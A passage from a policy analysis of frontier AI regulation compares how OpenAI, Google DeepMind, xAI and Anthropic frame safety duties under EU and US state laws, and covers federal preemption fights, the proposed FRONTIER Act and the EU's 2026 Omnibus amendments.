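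OpenAI's framework combines rules from different jurisdictions. Its definition of systemic risk, a term from EU law, includes the American thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The framework covers some risks from internal use, which the state laws address more directly than the EU does. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is on the EU's list of risks but not California's. OpenAI has separate incident response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, rather than for each jurisdiction. During the response, staff determine which authorities the company must notify and by when.

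A few of OpenAI's commitments apply only in Europe. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU Act. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company is responsible for complying with California's law. These separate practices are easy to maintain because they don't require OpenAI to build a different model for Europe.

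OpenAI's wording is also cautious. The EU Code calls for outsiders to evaluate models, with exceptions, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from external experts, possibly including independent evaluators. This loose wording gives a state attorney general less to enforce. The public document is only a summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version could contain firmer promises that Americans can't see.

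### Harmful manipulation as a marker

Most risks in these frameworks appear in both American and European rules, so their inclusion is weak evidence of which government's rules prompted it. Harmful manipulation is better evidence because it is in the Code but not in the three state laws. The Code makes it one of four risks that signatories must manage by default, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

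xAI provides the clearest case. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declared compliance with California's law and covered two major categories of risk. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) named four, including harmful manipulation, and its footnotes credit the EU Code for the list and for some of the terminology. The framework applies to xAI's frontier models in general, with no limit to those used in Europe. On paper at least, that is a Brussels effect.

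Anthropic's documents changed in a similar way. Its December 2025 announcement did not mention manipulation among the risks in its compliance framework, but the July 2026 description in its Transparency Hub does (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, listed on the same page, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic seems to have added manipulation because a regulator wanted it, though the company also says it studies election integrity and other societal risks outside both frameworks.

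The companies differ much more in what they do about manipulation than in whether they list it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical capability level for it, a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. xAI devotes a section to each of the other three risks but none to manipulation. The EU has led American companies to add manipulation to their frameworks, but so far some of those frameworks contain little about it.

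### Similar wording, different decisions

The companies also use some of the same wording. xAI's June framework defines harmful manipulation in the same words as Google's. xAI's passage on accepting risk repeats several of OpenAI's sentences almost exactly, including the phrase "sufficiency of implemented safeguards proportionate to the level of risk". OpenAI published its version a month earlier, so xAI probably borrowed the text, although both companies may have worked from an older source.

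One borrowed sentence commits xAI to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the sections on risk in xAI's framework define no tiers. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. A model in the second tier for cyberattacks, for example, can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. An outsider could therefore check an OpenAI decision against a published description of what the model can do, but would have much less to check an xAI decision against, even though someone comparing only the texts would find xAI closely aligned with OpenAI and with the Code.

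Developers also set different conditions for going ahead with a model. xAI's promise has the strictest wording, because it allows the company to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. xAI's promise may still constrain its developer least, because xAI has published so little about what would make a risk unacceptable.

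The Future of Life Institute similarly finds that the developers' frameworks, as a group, have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The GovAI researcher also criticizes Google's framework for mentioning escalation procedures without specifying who can block a release.

### Whether European measures apply elsewhere

In August 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American developers would stay in the EU and mostly follow its rules at home too. Like Siegmann and Anderljung, the advocacy group reasoned that separate versions might mean training two models. It also thought dropping incident tracking or security measures outside Europe would save too little to justify the trouble. The only incentive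 it saw for separate products, which it considered weak, was that evaluations might delay launches.

Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, argues that American developers already apply EU rules worldwide. Her main evidence is that leading American companies signed the Code, but a company can sign and still confine some measures to Europe, as OpenAI does with its report updates. The thesis is a legal argument about what the US Constitution would allow Congress to require. It contains no company-by-company data on evaluations, product versions or costs, so it cannot show how far American developers do this.

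The frameworks are better evidence, since the main risk assessments in OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's documents aren't limited to Europe. But they describe procedures, and don't show whether a company would have run the same tests without the Code. It would be stronger evidence if a developer ran a manipulation test on a model it planned to release only in the United States, which might be visible in published test results but not in a framework.

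Gmeiner offers a plausible reason why companies' public statements might understate the Brussels effect. Because the US federal government is hostile to EU regulation, an American developer may prefer to describe its European compliance as a local legal obligation, even if it uses the same procedures everywhere. Public statements could also overstate the effect if a company adds EU regulatory language to a worldwide document but changes nothing else.

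### Products held back from Europe

A developer can also respond to strict rules by launching late in Europe or leaving out a feature there. Gmeiner gives the example of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, whose AI features Meta did not release in the EU. She argues that a company can redesign an online service while it is running but can't retrain a device it has already sold. If complying requires a different design, staying out of the market may cost less.

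The argument is reasonable, but the glasses' absence from Europe doesn't establish that AI law was the cause. Gmeiner relies on a March 2026 Gizmodo article for the decision. She has in mind the duties for high-risk systems, which were not yet in force and which the EU has since postponed to December 2027 or later. She does not show that the glasses would count as high-risk. Meta could have been anticipating the duties, since hardware takes a long time to design, but it could also have been responding to privacy law or product rules.

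The Code gives its signatories little reason to delay a model in Europe alone. Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before its first external deployment, wherever that is. OpenAI and xAI also evaluate their models before deployment, and neither mentions territory. Once a company has done this work for an American launch, the main extra step for Europe is a report to the AI Office. So if a signatory launched months later in Europe, it would probably be for another reason, or because it was struggling with a part of the Act that the safety chapter doesn't cover.

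Developers also restrict models by type of customer. xAI reserves the right to give full functionality only to trusted partners and government agencies, and to offer businesses features that consumers don't get. Anthropic similarly shared Mythos first with selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Gmeiner, these were major American technology companies and financial institutions, and they got access before any European release. Europeans can therefore wait longer for a model because its developer considers it dangerous, even if no European rule caused the delay.

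### Where developers are based

Moving headquarters would do little to free a developer from these laws, so relocation should be rare. The little direct evidence in the companies' own documents is consistent with this. Anthropic still listed San Francisco as its headquarters in July 2026, nearly seven months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI has named an Irish company as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, which puts a responsible company with its own board inside the stricter jurisdiction. Neither fact shows where the companies train their models.

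Regulatory arbitrage would be harder to identify when a developer moves training abroad than when it moves its head office, because it could have ordinary commercial reasons, such as cheaper electricity, to put its next data centre in another country. An observer would need to know which sites the company had rejected and why, and none of the frontier laws requires companies to publish that.

### Open weights as a way across borders

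A developer can reach users in a strict market without having a local company by publishing a model's weights, which anyone there can download and run on their own machines. If the developer later withdraws the model, people who downloaded it still have their copies.

The EU's full duties formally apply to a Chinese developer that offers such a model in the EU if the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP or the AI Office designates it. None of the three Chinese companies named earlier has signed the Code, so each would have to show compliance in its own way. They also seem to have had less existing practice to build on. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with the practices of eight companies. It named a published framework for each of the five American companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

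The state laws cover fewer models because their compute threshold is ten times higher. In CSIS's count for May 2026, only xAI and OpenAI had models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so by those estimates the state laws would not have covered any Chinese model, whether its developer published the weights or sold access. That would change only if Chinese developers trained much larger models or the states lowered their threshold. Even then, a state would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or revenue there.

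Open models can also weaken safeguards at companies that obey the rules. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do. If they are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", it reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It can also decide that a model's weights are protected well enough because other companies give similar models the same level of protection.

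There is a sound argument for this, since withholding a dangerous ability from one more product prevents little harm if the ability is already freely available. But by the same reasoning, a model with weak safeguards from outside a regime can lower the standard inside it, even if no government changes its law. This effect grows as open models catch up with the best closed ones. Two developers could also each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's.

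Google writes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in Version 3.0, in force since February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse part of the new version.

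This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals' position. Under the new rule, Anthropic behaves somewhat like the conditionally safe developers in Han and colleagues' model, which copy their rivals. If every developer followed this rule, only one with a large lead would pause, so none would pause in a close race, when developers have the least time for safety work.

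The pressure came from other developers, and no government had offered Anthropic a weaker rule in return for investment, so the episode doesn't count as a race to the bottom between regulators. But it shows how little the patchwork protected this commitment. In December 2025 Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety practices as competition intensified. Two months later it changed the commitment, which was in its voluntary policy and not in the document it had written to comply with SB 53. Even if the commitment had been in that document, the law would have required Anthropic only to publish the change and justify it.

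Anthropic made the change publicly and says the new version reflects its current understanding of AI and catastrophic risk. Every three to six months, it now publishes reports on the risks of its systems and its decisions to continue development, which independent outsiders can review. The GovAI researcher thinks Google should publish similar reports. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than before but have less assurance that the company would stop development.

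### Lobbying for rules that bind rivals

A developer that expects to take costly precautions has a reason to want its competitors to take them too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has asked Congress for a federal law with much the same requirements. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic, which says the California law formalises what responsible developers already did. It gave a similar reason for signing the EU Code, writing that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Siegmann and Anderljung described this kind of lobbying in terms of companies seeking to bring European rules to their home countries, whereas Anthropic was asking governments to adopt a practice it had developed itself.

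Self-interest of this kind probably influences which rules a company supports, though it doesn't make the rules bad. The five core elements of Anthropic's federal proposal include a published safety framework, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. The proposal would apply only to the largest developers and leave technical methods flexible. Its core elements don't include independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, or incident reports, which all three states require.

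Anthropic says it wants a federal law for consistency across the country, but it didn't say in its December post whether that law should displace stricter state rules. If it did, a statute limited to the five elements could end the Illinois audits before the first one took place. If it only set a national minimum, Anthropic's rivals would have to meet it and states could still require more.

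## Federal attempts to replace US state laws

Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, they had not displaced any state frontier law. This is evidence about whether the patchwork of state laws is stable, but some attempts were much stronger than others, and surviving a weak attempt is little evidence of stability. Anthropic is one of many parties to the underlying dispute, which is about whether federal AI law should set a minimum or a maximum for state regulation.

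### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority, so opponents could not filibuster it. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

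When the Senate voted on the moratorium, no state had a frontier developer law. California's governor signed SB 53 almost three months later. The moratorium would have covered state AI laws of all kinds and put no federal safety rules in their place. The vote therefore shows that senators would not suspend state AI laws for a decade with nothing in return, but it is weak evidence of how they would vote on a narrower suspension in exchange for federal safety rules.

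Supporters of a moratorium then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes and which often carries unrelated measures. In a letter of 26 November 2025, published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opponents urged the leaders of both chambers to leave it out. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

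### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 two weeks after that letter. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the $42.5 billion federal BEAD broadband programme not spent on building networks.

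Neither measure repeals a state law, because an executive order only instructs the executive branch. A federal agency can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Because no federal statute governs frontier models, the task force would struggle to find a conflict. It could argue instead that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily or unlawfully compels companies to speak.

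The funding threat has a similar weakness, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even if the funding threat is lawful, it affects a state's broadband budget and does not change developers' duties.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". This route was more promising because Congress can displace state law, though the framework was only a request. It was also narrower than the moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework said Congress should let states enforce generally applicable child-protection laws.

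The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried another legal argument. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption allows a court to set aside a state law even if Congress never mentioned state law, for example because a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind judges. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the FTC's theory or the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

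### Colorado and Utah

Colorado changed its law while the federal government was challenging it. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, and was not aimed at frontier developers. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

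The order of events doesn't establish whether the lawsuits caused the rewrite or the legislature was ready to soften the law anyway. Either way, a state law can be weakened without the administration winning a preemption case, because the state can remove the disputed provisions itself.

In Utah, the White House intervened while the legislation was still a bill. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5%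 to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Federal pressure did less to deter New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 six days after the FTC's vote. Federal pressure may therefore be better at stopping new frontier laws in states governed by the president's party than at removing existing ones in other states. This reading is tentative because it rests on a few cases, and Colorado, which has a Democratic governor, fits it badly.

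### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety duties in exchange for limits on the states. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. They would also have had 15 days to report serious incidents, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The draft would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

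In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened "upon or after the deployment" of a model. Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as being "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded only that the draft could preempt all three.

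That caution was sensible, because requirements in the state acts can concern both development and deployment. California requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, but much of the report concerns tests that the developer ran beforehand. The state could have argued that this was a deployment rule while the developer argued that it was a development rule, and a court might have needed much of the three years to decide.

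The preemption clause drew opposition from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic, 98 Republican and one independent state legislator signed a letter demanding its removal. The Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected. The latter's president said that restricting state lawmakers "would be a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

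The draft's sponsors divided it into separate bills because the whole draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state acts. It sorts these companies into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

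| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

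The spending test would cover some companies that the states treat lightly. A developer with $30 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the bill, though its revenue would be far below the states' $500 million threshold. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had trained a very large model, with total AI spending under $1 billion, would have the heaviest state duties without counting as large under the bill.

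The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state acts has such a test. The test is loose, since a verifier that expects enormous benefits from a model could accept considerable risk. The bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct, so the main pressure on them to be strict would be the threat of losing their licence.

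The July bill moved from California's deadline for reporting incidents to the 72 hours used in New York and Illinois. It would also make unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable whether or not anyone had been hurt, closing the gap in the state laws on theft. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the act to them.

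The bill's emergency powers go well beyond anything in the state acts. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Under such a law, the government could have ordered Anthropic to hold Mythos back in April 2026 if the model had met the imminent-risk test.

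Other federal officials, including the president, could not restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. This limit might have constrained the June 2026 export control directive on Mythos and Fable, depending on the government's reasons for it. A directive issued for ordinary national security reasons would probably fall outside the clause.

### What the bill would do to state law

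Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law "that imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control of their own purchasing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

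The word "new" could mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, or obligations that a state creates after the act passes. California would have an interest in the second reading, which would leave SB 53 in force. The ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress would intend to override existing laws too. The summary supports that view, but a court would look first at the text.

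Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas, so the protections in California and Illinois would probably remain in force. New York's registration requirement would probably be preempted, because the clause expressly mentions registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. Michigan's pending bill sets its threshold by spending, so it might reach cheaper models that fall below the federal threshold. Section 9 would bar Michigan from applying its bill to those models, even though the federal act does not regulate them.

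The July text could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing the displaced duties at once, because Section 9 has no delayed start. The federal government would have until 28 August to set up its system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For up to a year, a developer could be free of California's framework duty before the federal one began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly welcomed the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

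The July bill won over some earlier doubters. Its sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and narrowed its effect on state law, and the consumer group Public Knowledge came to support it, according to a release from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. But the narrower clause has no expiry date, so it would bind states in its three areas until Congress changed the law, whereas the clause in the June draft would have lapsed after three years. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was still criticising a three-year limit on state law. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

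A Senate proposal would also override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office. Developers would report to the Department of Homeland Security instead.

### The November rewrite and the Illinois audits

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the state-law clause with what it called "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws weaker than its own rules but leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the exact test for a "more protective" law remained unknown. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to the same report, the new version would also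 add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

The Illinois audit duty, which begins in 2028, shows that much depends on whether the federal law is a floor or a ceiling, and just as much on what the law contains.

| Federal law | What happens to the Illinois audit | Outside audits a large developer must have |
|---|---|---|
| None | It begins in 2028 | Illinois only |
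| Ceiling with an audit duty, as in the July bill | It ends before it starts | Federal only |
| Ceiling without an audit duty | It ends before it starts | None |
| Floor with an audit duty | It survives if it is more protective | Federal, and perhaps Illinois as well |
| Floor without an audit duty | It survives | Illinois only |

Illinois would lose fairly little under the July bill. Developers would instead undergo a yearly federal audit, the largest would also have a verifier, and the Illinois attorney general could request the reports and sue over violations. The state would mainly lose the ability to act independently. If a later Congress dropped the federal audit but kept the ceiling, Illinois could not restore its own audit.

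A federal floor would preserve that independence, but someone would have to compare the two audits. Illinois's auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its duties under the state act. The federal auditor would check only compliance with the developer's framework, but the federal duty would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out, so neither law is plainly more protective. The result could also depend on whether single duties or whole laws are compared. Illinois's audit might be more protective than the federal one, while its act as a whole might be less protective than a federal act with emergency orders and licensed verifiers.

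If the statute named nobody to decide, the question would probably reach the courts when a developer refused to comply with a state rule or sued to block it. The courts would be slow and might disagree with each other. Congress could instead give the decision to the Under Secretary, who would be quicker but would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. A hostile administration could then threaten the state rule, as has happened with California's car standards. For a safety rule meant to last, the courts seem the better choice.

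Illinois's act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that requires independent audits. If a federal minimum standard included that requirement, developers might need only one audit in practice.

### Three frontier laws and a thousand bills

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The number enacted is more useful because most bills fail, but it still includes AI laws of every kind.

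Only three state laws target catastrophic risks from frontier developers, and as of December 2026 only California's is in force. California's is also the only one of the three that could have been among the 131 laws CCIA counted, because the count was published in November 2025, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois's law followed in 2026.

Other state laws also bind these companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its SB 942 concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the June draft would have displaced both. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, over CCIA's objections, and frontier developers also have to follow ordinary privacy and consumer law. Well over three state laws therefore affect them. But the FRONTIER Act would displace only laws in its three areas, so it would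 remove little of the larger burden that the thousand bills are meant to illustrate.

### CCIA, EPIC and the state legislators

At the 1 December panel, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that what matters is whether the country has a "harmonized national approach". He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard. CCIA estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

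These complaints apply poorly to the three frontier acts, though they are reasonable about technology law in general. The acts rarely conflict, and their heaviest duties don't apply to small businesses. CCIA's argument is stronger as a forecast. If ten more states passed frontier laws and each changed the audit or the deadline, developers would have a real coordination problem, which Congress could prevent more easily than it could undo.

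Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argues that a federal law that strong would in effect become the common standard, and that courts could resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal rules under ordinary preemption law. States would stay free to respond to new risks, but companies would still face the uncertainty they most want to remove, because a state could add another duty at any time. Combining the strongest protection on each point from several states could also produce a law more demanding than any state has been willing to pass.

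The state legislators argue instead that states act when Congress doesn't and can learn from one another. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The 203 signatories of the June letter also feared that technology companies would use a preemption clause in court against state laws it was not meant to cover. The breadth of the July clause gives that fear some support. However, state laws for frontier developers have varied little so far. The Illinois audit is the main experiment, and a federal ceiling imposed in 2027 would end it before its results were known.

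Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides the work in a similar way. His HB 286 would have regulated the same catastrophic risks, so he presumably sees a role for the states until Congress acts. The most defensible position may be that Congress sets rules for catastrophic risk, as Fiefia accepts, but states may set stricter ones, at least until federal enforcement has a record to judge.

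### After the November elections

The elections have made a ceiling much less likely. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still in committee without a vote. From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably use its own party's framework, and the November rewrite moves toward that framework.

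A federal floor might not pass either. President Trump can veto it, and it would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Companies that wanted a single standard would gain less from a floor and might lobby against it. Democrats also have to agree among themselves. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Similar rivalries helped defeat the early data-breach bills.

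The states face fewer obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, as well as attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of those five states has a frontier law, but their attorneys general could use ordinary consumer law against developers, and the FRONTIER Act would let them opt in to enforcing federal duties. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. This gives legislators a political reason to act, though many winning candidates spoke about data centres and surveillance rather than catastrophic risk.

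The administration has also turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House calls an Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord cannot displace state law, and no one can fine a company for ignoring it, though California could probably enforce any accord commitments on catastrophic risk that a company wrote into its safety framework. Signatories have committed to a form of outside audit that only Illinois will require by law, which weakens any later claim that such audits are impractical. But they could also argue that the accord makes state audits unnecessary.

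## How the EU, China and other governments have moved

Since 2025 the EU has amended its AI Act, South Korea and Japan have brought their first AI laws into force, and China has issued rules for chatbots that imitate people. Governments have also made many speeches and declarations about AI, but these commit them to little, so changes in law are better evidence of whether governments are converging, weakening their rules in turn, or keeping their differences.

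### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it delayed the rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring, by 16 months and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, by 12 months.

Other changes have no end date. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, explains several of them. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood the AI they worked with, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, a classification that can trigger the high-risk rules. Some concessions for small businesses now extend to somewhat larger ones.

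From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Frontier developers have to take these prohibitions into account because a general image generator can fall under them if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

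The duties on frontier models stayed in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the EU rolled back nothing that already applied. That holds for the frontier duties but is slightly too broad, because the staff-training duty, which was rolled back, had applied since February 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the frontier duties on 2 August 2026, the date set in 2024 and six days after the Omnibus took effect. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

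### Why the EU changed course

The official reason for the delay is that the EU's technical standards were late. In EU product law, a standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific tests a company can run. Without standards, companies subject to the high-risk rules would not have known what would satisfy a regulator. According to the preamble, member states were also late in setting up the bodies that supervise and check high-risk systems.

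The pattern of delays supports the explanation that technical standards were late, even though governments have an interest in giving a technical reason for a political retreat. The EU postponed the rules that lacked standards but not the frontier duties, for which the Code of Practice had been ready since July 2025. Late standards can't explain the permanent changes, though, since a company doesn't need a technical standard to train its staff.

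Worries about competitiveness explain those changes better. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued for cutting red tape in a September 2024 report on the European economy, and the Commission announced the following January that it would do so. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes a move towards deregulation, which supporters called essential for keeping pace with American and Chinese companies. Csernatoni thinks they misdiagnosed the problem and blames Europe's weakness in AI on too little funding, divided national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. She may be right, but politicians who believed that rules were the obstacle would still have cut them.

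The evidence that American pressure was a cause is weaker. The United States refused to sign the final declaration of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, and *Regulate or stagnate* accuses American technology companies of "ruthlessly lobbying European lawmakers". This shows that there was pressure, but not that it changed the law. If Washington had dictated the Omnibus, the biggest concession would probably have been relief from the frontier duties, which fall mainly on American companies. American pressure may still have helped Europeans who already wanted a delay.

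The Omnibus therefore resembles a race to the bottom in one way, because the EU relaxed rules partly out of concern for its industry. But it relaxed rules that burden many European businesses and kept the ones that bind frontier developers, much as the strict government in the governments' game would.

### Few copies of the AI Act

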